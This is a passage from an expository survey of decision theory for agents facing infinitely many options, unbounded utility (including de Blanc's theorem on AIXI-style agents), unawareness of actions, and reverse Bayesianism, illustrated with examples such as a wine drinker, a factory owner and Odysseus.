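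*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) calls the common problem "discontinuity at infinity", meaning that a sequence of choices converges to a limit much worse than the choices leading up to it. People in these cases can be money-pumped even though their preferences have no obvious defect. The paper concludes that if no proposed solution works, money-pump arguments are invalid. A defender of Gustafsson could reply that his pumps need only a few offers. Similarly, Arntzenius and colleagues reject Dutch book arguments only when there are infinitely many bets.

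### Choosing without a best option

Near-optimality is a useful standard when the supremum is finite. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that God lets someone choose any finite lifespan. If the utility of a longer life levels off, she can get close to the supremum by choosing a very large number of years. If every year adds the same utility, the supremum is infinite and no choice is close to it. In that case, they say only that asking for two years is better than asking for one.

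Even when the supremum is finite, the agent has to choose a margin, meaning how far below the supremum she will settle. With a margin of 0.01, the drinker waits until day 99, and with a margin of 0.001, she waits until day 999. Since she loses nothing by waiting, she has reason to prefer the second margin to the first, and the same reason to prefer a still smaller margin to the second.

A nearly optimal strategy can also require more memory than an optimal one. Mayr and Munday consider agents that maximise the probability that their rewards keep returning to zero or above, or arbitrarily close to it. If an optimal strategy exists, some optimal strategy needs no memory, provided it can randomise. If none exists, a nearly optimal strategy may need a step counter and one extra bit of memory.

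Satisficing has a similar difficulty. In the search problems, the cost of another look determined the aspiration level. The drinker loses nothing by waiting, so if she opens the bottle at a quality of 0.9, she gives up a guaranteed improvement for no benefit. She can reply that she had to stop somewhere and that 0.9 is far better than never drinking the wine, but this doesn't justify stopping at 0.9 rather than at a higher quality.

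Pollock came to think that rational agents should not look for an optimal plan at all. His *Against Optimality* describes an office robot that must deliver a copy of a document to one of two offices. Suppose delivering to office 1 is worth 10, delivering to office 2 is worth 8, and recharging the battery is worth 5. The plan "office 2, then recharge" beats "office 1", but "office 1, then recharge" beats both. Almost any plan of limited scope has a better competitor, because one can add a useful but unrelated errand to a rival plan.

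Comparing complete policies avoids this, since a complete policy already covers every errand. But Pollock (2013), in *Publications*, also doubts that a best complete plan must exist or that a real agent could find it. He proposes that the agent find a good master plan and improve it when it finds a better one. Pollock (2005), in *Plans And Decisions*, describes decision-making as "a non-terminating process without a precise target". This is sensible advice for the robot, which has to act while it plans. But if the drinker plans to open her bottle on day 99 and always adopts a better plan when she thinks of one, she will never open it. She also needs a rule for when to stop improving her plan.

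Binding oneself to a plan prevents the worst results. If Eve can irrevocably commit herself to stopping after the first million pieces, she stays in the Garden. Merely intending to stop does not help her, because after a million pieces she has as good a reason to take the next one as she had at the start. A resolute chooser would still refuse the next piece because it was not in her plan.

The commitment must also be perfect. Suppose Eve plans to refuse every piece after the millionth, but each time has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking it anyway. Because she is offered infinitely many pieces, she will take infinitely many of them with probability 1. Even perfect commitment doesn't settle how many pieces she should take, because for every plan she could commit to, there is a better one.

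Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that an Eve who can't bind herself is rational but unlucky. They reject the alternative view that her series of choices is irrational even though no single choice is, because people make decisions one at a time, so a rule about the whole series could never move anyone to act. Their defence of standard decision theory relies on the principle that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this principle has surprising implications in other debates and suggests rejecting it. For example, it seems to excuse the person with hyperbolic discounting who plans to wait for 110 and then takes 100, because she too would do better if she could bind herself. However, her ranking of the two rewards changes over time, whereas Eve always wants the same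 things.

A harsher view is that if every option is worse than another, every choice is wrong. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) raises the question of what morality requires in such cases. The drinker can fault herself whatever she does, since she could always have had better wine without giving anything up. But if opening the bottle on day 99 is as wrong as never opening it, calling both wrong doesn't help her choose. Ranking the options does, because it shows that day 99 is better than day 3 and that both are better than never. She then has to pick a day arbitrarily, as she would between two equally good options, except that here she knows she is passing up a better one.

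### Unbounded utility

The drinker's utilities never exceed 1, so expected utility is at least well defined for every policy. When utility has no upper limit, it may not be. In the St Petersburg game, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes it, a coin pays $2 if it first lands heads on the first flip, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The expected payoff is

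½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no finite total. If utility equals money, a player should pay any finite fee for one game, although she has only a 1 in 512 chance of winning more than $1,000. If she wins $1,024, she should give it back for another game, and the same is true of any other prize. Like the drinker, she would never keep what she has.

Cramer's and Bernoulli's idea that extra money matters less the more one has does not solve the problem if utility is unbounded, because the game can instead offer prizes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in its basic form avoids the problem by assuming finitely many outcomes. If lotteries can have infinitely many prizes, ranking the game by expected utility violates continuity. Continuity requires some gamble between nothing and a ticket for the game to be exactly as good as a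 sure $2, but any chance of the ticket, however small, has infinite expected utility.

When stakes are unbounded, a series of individually attractive bets can also guarantee a loss. In an example from Arntzenius and colleagues, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. Bet 1 pays $3 if tails comes on the first toss and loses $1 if it never comes. Bet 2 loses $4 if tails comes on the first toss and pays $9 if it comes on the second. Bet 3 loses $10 if tails comes on the second toss and pays $21 if it comes on the third, and the stakes continue to rise in this way. The first n bets together have an expected value of 2 − 1/2ⁿ dollars, so each further bet is worth accepting. But anyone who accepts them all always loses exactly $1. If tails comes, one bet wins and the next loses $1 more than that win, and if tails never comes, Bet 1 loses $1. The full set therefore has an expected value of −$1,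 even though the expected values of the separate bets add up to $2.

### De Blanc's theorem

de Blanc (2018), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves a more general result about agents that consider every computable environment. One such agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- At each step the agent chooses an action and receives a perception, which depends on its actions so far.
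- It gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could produce, and some program can calculate a lower bound for each of these probabilities. One way to do this is to list all programs and give the nth one a weight of 1/2ⁿ.
- Its utility depends only on the infinite sequence of its perceptions.
- Its utility is unbounded above in a way that a program can check. For any number, the program can find a finite series of perceptions that guarantees a higher utility.

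Every policy therefore has infinite or undefined expected utility. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility is undefined.

The proof relies on the fact that short programs can produce enormous numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs in a list produces. No computable function stays above B(n) for all large n. For each of these numbers, there is an environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far and then provides perceptions with at least that much utility. These environments become less probable further down the list, but a program can compute a positive lower bound on their probabilities. For infinitely many of them, the utility is therefore greater than 1 divided by the probability, so each adds at least 1 to the expected utility and the total has no finite value.

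Further evidence does not help, because these environments fit whatever the agent has observed. Taking the difference in expected utility between two policies does not help either. These environments cancel out of the difference, since they provide the same perceptions whatever the agent does, but the agent must also consider environments that provide the valuable perceptions only if its next action is to turn left, and others that do so only if it turns right. The difference between a policy that turns left and one that turns right then contains infinitely many terms above 1 and infinitely many below −1, so it is undefined too.

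De Blanc suggests several solutions. The simplest is to require bounded utility, which makes every expected utility finite. A discounted MDP with bounded rewards, such as the one for the owner's machine, meets this requirement.

Arntzenius and colleagues would rather not require utility to be bounded. They describe a man, Methuselah, who would give up a certain $1 for any chance of extra life, however small, if the number of extra years were large enough. His preferences seem coherent, but no bounded utility function fits them. If a dollar is worth 1 and nothing is worth more than a million, then no prize is worth giving up a dollar for a chance of less than one in a million. Still, de Blanc's theorem raises a problem for Methuselah. If his utility depends on his perceptions and he gives some probability to every computable environment, he can't compare any policies by expected utility. Even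 when utility is bounded, there may be no best option, as the wine example shows.

The agent could instead give some environments zero probability, but then no later evidence could raise that probability, even if one of those environments were the real one. It could also keep every environment and make the probabilities fall faster than the utilities rise. But then its beliefs would depend on its desires, and Savage's theory keeps the two separate. De Blanc also mentions uncomputable utility functions. An agent that valued sequences of perceptions by the length of the shortest program that produces them would have unbounded utility but finite expected utility. It is hard to see why anyone would want this utility function.

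### Optimal policies with unbounded rewards

Unbounded rewards are less of a problem when the agent has a definite model. Dufour and Genadot (2017) prove in *On the expected total reward with unbounded returns for Markov decision processes* that an optimal policy exists under conditions that allow non-compact action sets and rewards unbounded above and below. In one of their examples, the actions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the rewards have no upper limit.

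Their conditions require strong coercivity instead of compactness. Roughly, if a sequence of actions does not approach any available action, its rewards must fall without limit. Suppose a shop can spend any amount a on advertising and makes a profit of 10√a − a. Spending has no upper limit, but the shop loses money if it spends more than 100, so the best amount must lie between 0 and 100, and it is 25. The repairs that cost 5 + 1/n do not meet this requirement, because their costs approach 5 but no repair costs exactly 5.

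Dufour and Genadot also require that the most any policy can expect to gain in total after step n shrinks to zero as n grows. The undiscounted wine example violates this condition because a policy can always wait until after step n to collect a gain of nearly 1. The discounted wine example satisfies it, and the trust example does so only if the annual risk of losing everything is high enough to outweigh the growth. Dufour and Genadot also require, with some exceptions in both cases, that transition probabilities vary continuously and that states with very large rewards add little to the expected total under any policy.

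These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and checking them requires a model with known transition probabilities. De Blanc's agent has no such model, and its prior gives weight to environments in which the largest rewards lie arbitrarily far in the future. An agent can therefore have both unbounded rewards and an optimal policy if it uses a model that limits how much improbable events contribute to expected reward, but not if it gives weight to every computable possibility.

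## Actions the agent is not aware of

The factory owner has never thought of selling her worn machine to the dealer, which would leave her 5.6 better off than repairing it. She therefore can't describe the option she is missing, unlike the drinker, who has no best day to open her bottle but can describe every day she rejects. Unless someone tells the owner about it, she can only search for actions she can't yet name, and decide what to believe about them when she finds them.

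### Unaware, doubtful or mistaken

Suppose the owner has thought of selling, but sees only one chance in a thousand that a dealer would pay 70 and expects no other buyers. Asking around is then worth 0.001 × 5.6 = 0.0056 to her, so she won't do it if it costs 0.01. Her estimate may be bad, but it gives her a reason not to ask, and better evidence could change it. If selling has never occurred to her, she has no estimate to change. This differs from giving a sale zero probability, because someone who thinks a sale is impossible can still say what she is ruling out and refuse to bet on it. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adopts the description of unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Asking the owner how likely a sale is would make her aware of the possibility.

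An agent can also know of an action but be wrong about its effects. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the disease but did not know that the bowls contributed to it.

Such mistakes can last. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, contrast a colonial governor with an imaginary tribe. The governor pays a bounty for dead cobras, people start breeding cobras to collect it, and he learns that he was wrong when the number of snakes grows. The tribe performs a ritual before every dawn because its members believe that the sun would not rise without it. The sun always rises, so they never see anything that contradicts their belief. The paper calls this a steady state,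 in which the action that looks best under a belief produces only observations that the belief can explain. Skipping the ritual once would correct the tribe's belief, and its members know they could skip it. The owner cannot run a similar test, because she does not know that selling is an option. But the two kinds of ignorance can overlap, since one could also describe the governor as unaware that people might breed snakes.

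### An action for finding actions

An agent that doesn't suspect it is missing anything will simply plan with the actions it has. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study an agent that does suspect it. To an ordinary MDP they add:

- the states and actions that the agent is aware of at the start;
- an explore action, available in every state, which leaves the state unchanged but may make the agent aware of a new action there;
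- a discovery probability D(j, t), the chance that the t-th exploration in a state succeeds if j actions are still hidden there and the previous t − 1 explorations found nothing;
- a reward for exploring successfully and another, no larger, for exploring in vain.

Exploring might mean thinking in a game of chess, or pressing random buttons in a video game without instructions. D can't fall as j rises, because finding a hidden action is easier when there are more of them. How D changes with t depends on the search. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it with each place she rules out. Someone looking for a proof may become less hopeful with each failure, because there may be no proof. If each exploration tests a possible action at random, D stays the same as t rises.

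The agent learns to play near-optimally if, for any margin ε and any failure probability δ, its average reward eventually comes within ε of a fully informed agent's with probability at least 1 − δ. The comparison includes only policies that approach their long-run average reward within a given number of steps, because even a fully informed agent may need a long time to reach a rewarding state.

Consider a single state with one known action and one better action that is hidden. The agent knows that the hidden action exists and what it pays, but not what it is. Suppose first that the t-th try succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1)². Since

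1 − 1/(t + 1)² = [t/(t + 1)] × [(t + 2)/(t + 1)],

almost everything cancels when we multiply these factors together, and the chance that the first t tries all fail is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)). This never falls below one half. However long the agent searches, it has less than an even chance of finding the action.

Now suppose that the t-th try succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1). The chance that the first t tries all fail is

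½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1),

which shrinks to zero. The table compares the chance of having found the action in these two cases with a search whose every try succeeds 1% of the time.

| Tries | 1/(t + 1)² | 1/(t + 1) | Always 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 1% |
| 9 | 45% | 90% | 8.6% |
| 99 | 49.5% | 99% | 63% |
| 999 | 49.95% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

The search with the lowest initial chance of success does best in the end, because its chance doesn't decline. Even in the second case, where the agent is certain to succeed eventually, the average number of tries is infinite because rare searches go on for so long.

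In general, whether the agent is sure to find the action eventually depends on whether the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … is finite. Each factor 1 − D is at most e^(−D), so the chance of failing t times in a row is at most e raised to minus the sum of the first t terms. If the sum is infinite, this chance shrinks to zero. If the sum is finite and no single try is certain to succeed, the terms from some point on add up to less than one half, so the tries from that point on all fail with probability at least one half. The finitely many earlier tries also have some chance of all failing, so the agent may never find the action.

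Halpern and colleagues prove that the same condition applies to MDPs with more than one state. If the sum is infinite, an algorithm can learn to play near-optimally. If it is finite, no algorithm can do so in every MDP that fits what the agent knows, provided that no try is certain to succeed and a hidden action could beat the known ones. Knowing how many actions there are doesn't remove this limit. The condition uses D(1, t) even when many actions are hidden, because the state that matters might contain only one of them.

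The speed of learning depends on how fast the sum grows. If the first T terms add up to at least a constant multiple of ln T, plus or minus a constant, the agent can learn in polynomial time. The search with probabilities 1/(t + 1) meets this condition. If the sum grows only like ln(ln T), the chance of failure falls roughly like 1/ln T, and reducing it to 1% takes about e¹⁰⁰ tries, or more than 10⁴³.

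### URMAX

The algorithm that achieves this, URMAX, extends Brafman and Tennenholtz's RMAX. RMAX assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough in a state yields the largest possible reward. It plans on that assumption, so it either earns nearly as much as possible or ends up trying something unfamiliar. Once it has tried the action enough times there, it replaces the assumption with the frequencies and rewards it has observed.

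URMAX treats exploring in much the same way, but adds a stopping rule. For N states, it explores each state until the discovery probabilities add up to ln(4N/δ). By the bound above, if an action is still hidden there, the chance of having found nothing is at most δ/(4N). URMAX then sets the reward for exploring in that state to minus infinity, so it never explores there again. With one state, δ = 0.01 and discovery probabilities of 1/(t + 1), this takes 609 explorations. The bound is loose, and 399 would be enough.

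The agent may not know the number of states or actions, the largest reward, or how long good policies take to approach their long-run average reward. The URMAX algorithm therefore starts with small guesses and raises them all by one each round. It starts again with larger guesses if it finds a reward, state or action that the current guesses don't allow for. Between rounds it follows the best policy found so far for long enough that the next round of searching barely lowers its average reward. It never stops, because it has no way to determine when its guesses are large enough.

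Halpern and colleagues apply the result to learning to fly a helicopter. The possible control movements can be reduced to a finite set, and testing them at random gives a constant probability of discovery, so learning takes polynomial time. They also conclude that engineers should program a robot's actions by hand if discovering them would take exponential time. But a constant probability can still be too small to be useful. If the only useful action is one of the 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, random testing satisfies the condition for learning but would almost certainly not find that text within a human lifetime.

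The guarantee also requires the agent to know D. Whether the sum is finite depends on tries arbitrarily far in the future, so the agent cannot determine this from past searches. D also determines how much failed searches should lower the probability that a hidden action exists. Suppose the agent initially puts this probability at 50%. After 99 failures, it falls to about 1% if D is 1/(t + 1), but only to about 34% if D is 1/(t + 1)².

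Long-run averages also leave out the reward an agent gives up while searching. Suppose that the known action gives a reward of 1 per step, the hidden one gives 2, exploring gives 0, and the agent discounts with γ = 0.9. Using the known action forever is worth 10. If the agent explores once more and then stops searching, success is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 and failure 0.9 × 10 = 9, so another try is worthwhile only if its chance of success is more than 1/9. If try t succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1), the eighth try breaks even and later ones lower the expected value. The agent should therefore stop after seven failures, which happen with probability 1/8, even though searching forever would find the better action with probability 1.

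### What to believe after a discovery

When the owner learns about the dealer, she has to fit the option of selling into beliefs she formed before she knew about it. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't do this, because it only rules out or reweights possibilities already in the model. Karni and Vierø propose a rule for adding new possibilities.

They build the states from the acts and consequences that the agent knows. A state assigns one consequence to every act, so it settles what would happen whatever the agent did. Suppose that the owner can repair her machine or run it as it is, and that either act leads to a profit or a loss. Two acts with two possible consequences each make four states:

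| State | Repair | Run | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | profit | profit | 0.4 |
| 2 | profit | loss | 0.3 |
| 3 | loss | profit | 0.2 |
| 4 | loss | loss | 0.1 |

Repairing makes a profit with probability 0.7 and running with probability 0.6.

A third act, selling, might also lead to a profit or a loss, so each of the four states splits in two, making eight. If she instead discovers a third consequence, such as a fire, each of the two original acts has three possible results, which makes nine states. Four of these are the old ones, and in the other five at least one act leads to a fire.

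Under reverse Bayesianism, the old states keep their relative probabilities. Karni and Vierø derive this by requiring the agent to rank two acts as it did before the discovery whenever the acts have the same results in all the new states. For example, the owner was indifferent between a bet worth 3 units of utility in state 1 and a bet worth 4 units in state 2, because 0.4 × 3 = 0.3 × 4. Neither bet yields anything in the new states, so she must still be indifferent, and the two probabilities must stay in the ratio 4:3. A similar condition covers new acts. The approach is called reverse Bayesianism because Bayesian updating returns her to her original probabilities if she later learns that fires are impossible.

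In the fire example, the rule fixes the proportions 4:3:2:1 among the old states, but not their total probability. If the new states receive 0.2 in total, the old ones fall to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. If the new states receive 0.5, the old ones fall to 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05.

Adding a new action, selling, splits each state in two according to whether selling makes a profit. The two halves of state 1 together keep its probability of 0.4, and likewise for the other states. Repairing therefore still makes a profit with probability 0.7 and running with 0.6, so the owner's comparison of her old actions stays the same. But the rule doesn't determine how each state's probability is divided between its halves. Selling could make a profit with any probability from 0 to 1, so the rule doesn't help her decide whether to sell.

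Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't provide the probabilities an agent starts with either. In both theories, the missing probabilities are inferred from the agent's preferences, which for reverse Bayesianism means its preferences over the larger set of acts. This is a fair defence of reverse Bayesianism as a standard of consistency, but it doesn't help an owner who wants to know what to think of the dealer's offer.

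Chakravarty and colleagues ask how much more information would settle everything. If the owner learns that a sale makes a profit with probability 0.6, and if the results of different acts are statistically independent, she can divide every old state in the proportion 6:4. State 1 becomes 0.24 with a profitable sale and 0.16 with a losing one. If a profitable sale has a correlation of 0.5 with state 1, their formula gives

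0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.36,

and the losing half of state 1 keeps only 0.04. The choice between repairing, running and selling depends only on each act's own chances, so the correlation makes no difference to it. It matters if the owner will see the result of one act before choosing another.

The agent must assign a new consequence a probability for each act that can cause it. Suppose repairing the machine causes a fire with probability 0.1 and running it causes one with probability 0.2. If these risks are independent, the old states together have probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the new ones have 0.28. Chakravarty and colleagues expect independence to hold for some pairs of risks, such as groundwater pollution from fracking and fires from imported gas. It fails for the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, since both depend on how common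 the virus is. Faulty wiring in the factory would likewise make fires more likely whether or not the owner repaired the machine.

### Objections to keeping the old ratios

The philosopher Anna Mahtani raised a problem about how the agent describes the possibilities. Here is a version for the machine. It has stopped, and the owner thinks that either the motor or the belt has failed, with a probability of one half each. The belt is the only mechanical part she knows of, so she also gives a mechanical fault a probability of one half. Then she realises that there may be a gearbox. If she gives the gearbox 0.2 and keeps the ratio of motor to belt, the motor and the belt get 0.4 each. A mechanical fault now has probability 0.6, so the ratio of motor to mechanical fault has changed from 1:1 to 2:3. She can keep both ratios only if she gives the gearbox zero probability.

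One can reply that the rule applies to states, not to every phrase that describes them. If her old states were "motor" and "belt", the gearbox is a new state, and she should keep the ratio between the old two. But if they were "electrical" and "mechanical", the gearbox divides the second state, and the motor should stay at 0.5. We can't tell from her earlier preferences which description is right, because she would have paid the same for a bet on the belt as for a bet on a mechanical fault. The rule gives a definite answer only after someone has chosen the states, and that choice affects the probability she should now give to a motor failure.

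Philosophers have also objected that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Suppose the machine rattled before it stopped. The owner had thought a failing bearing and a sound machine equally likely, and that a machine with a failing bearing would rattle 80% of the time and a sound one 20%. The rattle therefore led her to favour a failing bearing by 4 to 1. Then a mechanic mentions that the cover may be loose, which had never occurred to her. If one cover in four is loose, and a loose cover always rattles, a sound machine rattles 40% of the time and a failing one 85%. The odds fall to about 2 to 1, so she would be unreasonable to keep the old ratio, even though she has heard no new noise.

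A defender of the rule can say that the agent's old states tacitly assumed a tight cover. Among machines with tight covers the odds are still 4 to 1, and all the change comes from the states she has added. This works if she had been assuming a tight cover. If she had never thought about the cover, her old states did not specify whether it was tight, and the discovery divides each of them in two. The rule then requires the overall odds to stay at 4 to 1, which is wrong.

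Another defence limits the rule to discoveries that have no bearing on the old possibilities. This is reasonable, but the agent then has to judge whether a discovery is relevant before applying the rule, and new actions often are relevant. A dealer who pays 70 for a worn machine may know that such machines last longer than the owner thinks, in which case the owner should also become more confident about running hers. Keeping the old ratios is therefore a sensible starting point for an agent with no reason to change them, but not a general requirement of rationality.

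### Evidence from experiments

Experiments have tested the theory's claims that people keep the old ratios and that a discovery leaves their attitude to familiar risks unchanged. Chakravarty and colleagues cite experiments on the ratios by Becker and colleagues (2021), whose results were consistent with reverse Bayesianism. They also cite a criticism by Chambers and Hayashi (2018), who show that after the discovery of a new consequence the theory makes no unique prediction about choices among the acts people can actually perform. In the fire example, the owner might keep preferring to repair the machine or switch to running it, depending on how likely she thinks each is to start a fire. An experimenter therefore has to measure beliefs about the old states separately, for example with bets, to find out whether the ratios have changed.

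The evidence is divided on whether learning of new possibilities changes an agent's attitude to risk. Karni and Vierø assume that it doesn't alter how an agent ranks lotteries over outcomes it already knew. In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), they report that Ma and Schipper tested this assumption and could not reject it. Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov found that experiencing a setting in which participants did not fully know what could happen affected their attitude to risk. Ma and Schipper object to the design because participants probably suspected afterward that there were still possibilities they hadn't been told about, so their choices might reflect a fear of the unknown and not a new attitude to known risks.

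According to Chakravarty and colleagues, Dominiak and Tserenjigmid proved that this assumption follows from the theory's other axioms. So if discoveries do change people's attitudes to familiar risks, people must also violate expected utility at a given level of awareness or one of the conditions that preserve the old ratios.

### Valuing what one cannot describe

In the original theory of reverse Bayesianism, each discovery takes the agent by surprise, however many it has made before. Karni and Vierø's later paper adds a consequence, x, to those the agent considers. It means "none of the above" and may stand for one unknown consequence, many or none.

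In one example, each of two medicines can succeed, fail, or have an effect that nobody has imagined, called x. A state specifies which of these three consequences each medicine would have, so there are nine states. The agent can fully describe what both medicines would do in four of them, but in the other five at least one medicine leads to x.

Karni and Vierø want to infer beliefs and utilities from choices, so every bet must be one that someone could settle. Nobody can deliver an unknown effect in a state where no such effect turns up. Karni and Vierø therefore allow an act to yield x only in the five states where something new turns up. Adding "something else" to the list of consequences in a standard model would break this restriction, because the agent would have to evaluate receiving x for certain.

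With suitable axioms, the agent still maximises expected utility, and the unknown outcome x has a utility of its own. Suppose success has utility 1 and failure has utility 0. The old medicine succeeds with probability 0.6 and has been used for so long that the patient expects no surprises from it. The new one succeeds with probability 0.7, fails with probability 0.2 and leads to x with probability 0.1. Its expected utility is 0.7 + 0.1 × u(x), compared with 0.6 for the old one, so the patient should choose it if u(x) is greater than −1. If she is indifferent between the two medicines, she considers x as much worse than failure as failure is worse than success. A more adventurous patient might give x a positive utility.

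Choices can also show that someone expects results she can't foresee specifically. Suppose the patient would rather bet on the new medicine succeeding than on the old one, but takes the old one herself. If success and failure were the only results she considered, taking a medicine would be the same as betting on it, and the two choices would conflict. She must also have some other result in mind, even if she can't say what it is.

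After a discovery, the agent may think that less, more or the same amount remains to be discovered. When explorers mapped a region, fewer regions remained unmapped, but the discovery of the structure of DNA raised new questions as well as answering old ones. Karni and Vierø measure the change by the agent's willingness to bet that something it can't describe will happen. If the patient discovers a side effect, her probability of a further surprise might fall from 0.1 to 0.05 or rise to 0.2. The theory can represent either change but has no rule for choosing between them, so a patient who has had many surprises must judge for herself how likely another one is.

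Karni and Vierø suggest using the same method for Savage's small worlds. Someone planning a journey leaves out most of what she knows, and may worry that she has left out something important. She can add an extra consequence, "something I forgot", and assign it a probability and a value that reflects how much she fears it. A brief reminder would be enough for her to replace it with a specific description of what she forgot.

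An agent that knows it may be unaware of some possibilities can't choose a complete policy at the outset that is sure to remain optimal. In *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø 2021), this is because a discovery may change both the outcomes the agent can distinguish and how it values its prospects. The agent makes the best plan it can describe, using an estimate of its own future utility function. If it later changes course, it still regards the original plan as right given what it was aware of at the time. This is weaker than the consistency that Bellman's method relies on, but changing course doesn't mean the agent was careless or weak-willed. When Vierø applies the model to an investor who may encounter dividends of a kind never seen before, asset prices fluctuate more than they would if awareness never grew.

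All of this concerns unknown consequences of known actions. Karni and Vierø left the anticipation of new actions to future work, and in 2021 Vierø, who keeps the set of actions fixed, noted that nobody had yet addressed it even for a single discovery. The explore action partly fills this gap by letting the agent search for actions it can't name. But to decide when to stop exploring, the agent in the discounted example had to know that the hidden action gave a reward of 2. At that reward, a try is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 1/9, while at a reward of 10 the threshold falls to 1/81. An owner who suspects only that there is an action she hasn't thought of knows neither her chance of finding it nor its value.

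## Actions that cannot be listed in advance

The factory owner who has never thought of selling her machine could learn of that option from the dealer, but nobody can tell her about a repair that her supplier will invent next year. She still has to decide today what to buy and which contracts to sign, and a good decision may depend on what she will be able to do later.

### Small worlds

Savage called whatever a person is uncertain about "the world", and defined a state as a description of it that leaves out nothing relevant. If a cook cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen, his world has two states, because that egg is either good or rotten. The rotten state covers 2¹¹ = 2,048 states of the larger world of all twelve eggs. Savage usually made a small world this way, by ignoring differences between states. He considered using one world for every decision, such as the entire history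 of the universe, but thought this too vague and suspected that nobody could make it precise without leaving something out.

Because the cook ignores some differences between possible futures, he can only estimate the utility of an outcome. In his small world, breaking a good egg into the bowl leads to a six-egg omelet. But a pleasant breakfast or a kitchen fire could follow, so the omelet is not the final outcome, and the utility he gives it has to cover everything he has left out.

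Ken Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* explains Savage's distinction between small and large worlds with two proverbs Savage quoted. In a small world one can always "look before you leap", but in a large world one can't cross some bridges before coming to them.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, describes what a person must do before using Savage's theory. Savage's axioms require only that her judgments be consistent, and those judgments begin as gut feelings. She has to ask what she would believe after every piece of news she might receive, and adjust her answers until they fit together. Following Bayes' rule then means sticking to the answers she has already worked out. If there is too much possible news to consider, she can't finish this process, and Binmore sees no reason why she should always follow the rule.

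Suppose the owner thinks a strike is more likely than a flood to close her factory this year, but hasn't thought hard about either because a closure seems improbable. Then she learns that the factory will close. Bayes' rule divides both probabilities by the probability of a closure, so a strike must remain the more likely cause. But the news also gives her a reason to think harder, and she may realise how close the river is. On Binmore's view, it would be foolish not to think again, and she may reasonably change her mind about which cause is more likely.

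Binmore compares people who apply Savage's theory everywhere to people who apply Euclid's geometry to the whole Earth. The angles of a triangle in a field add up to very nearly 180°, but those of a triangle drawn across a continent add up to noticeably more. The comparison is fair as a warning, but geographers have a better geometry for large triangles, while Binmore offers no complete theory for large worlds.

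### Four trees for Odysseus

In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2026) tries to extend expected utility to agents whose models keep growing. An enlivened decision tree gains branches as the agent moves through it, and no single model contains every branch it could gain.

Hammond's main example is Ulysses, whose story earlier illustrated a change of preferences. Hammond retells it as a series of four decision trees, and the sorceress Kirke supplies the last two. To compare the trees, suppose that dying has utility 0, getting home late 6, getting home early 8, and getting home early after hearing the Sirens 10.

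| Tree | Choices | Best plan | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sailor | Sail near the island or avoid it | Sail near | 8 |
| Sophisticated sailor | As above, but anyone who sails near must then choose whether to go on or stay and die | Avoid the island | 6 |
| Kirke's first | As above, but the crew can block all ears with wax before they hear the song | Sail near and use wax | 8 |
| Kirke's final | As above, but the crew can bind Odysseus to the mast and leave his ears open | Sail near, wax the crew's ears and bind Odysseus | 10 |

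In the second tree, the sailor predicts that he would stay if he heard the song, so sailing near is worth 0.

Each plan is optimal in its own tree, but the recommended first move changes twice. Moving from one tree to the next differs from ordinary learning because the naive sailor's tree had no branch for the Sirens, and so no probability that he could raise later. Death on the island first appears as an outcome in the second tree, and only the last tree includes a way for Odysseus to hear the song and be sure of surviving.

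It also matters how early the agent adds a missing branch to its decision tree. Odysseus can decide to be bound after he has steered towards the island, as long as he does so before hearing the song. The naive sailors also discovered the missing branch, but too late to act on it.

However, Kirke could have drawn all four trees at the start, so Odysseus was merely unaware of actions that someone else knew about. Hammond's chess example has a similar limitation, because the rules fix every possible game even though no player can examine them all. His investor is a better example of options that nobody can list, because she decides how much to save before anyone has invented some of the goods she will be able to buy.

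### Deciding with an unfinished tree

Hammond proposes that the agent repeat three steps:

1. After each decision, reduce the tree to the continuation tree that is still relevant.
2. Enrich that tree with possibilities it left out.
3. Make the decision that maximises expected utility in the enriched tree.

The first and last steps are routine. In the middle step, the agent has to decide how much detail is enough, and Hammond thinks Simon's satisficing belongs here. The agent settles for a good enough model and then chooses the best action in it.

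A chess game shows what can happen when someone skips the middle step. In 2006 the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost to the program Deep Fritz because he overlooked a checkmate in one move. He had first considered the losing queen move five moves earlier and had rechecked his calculations after every move. Hammond's interpretation is that Kramnik kept working through his old model and never added the missing threat.

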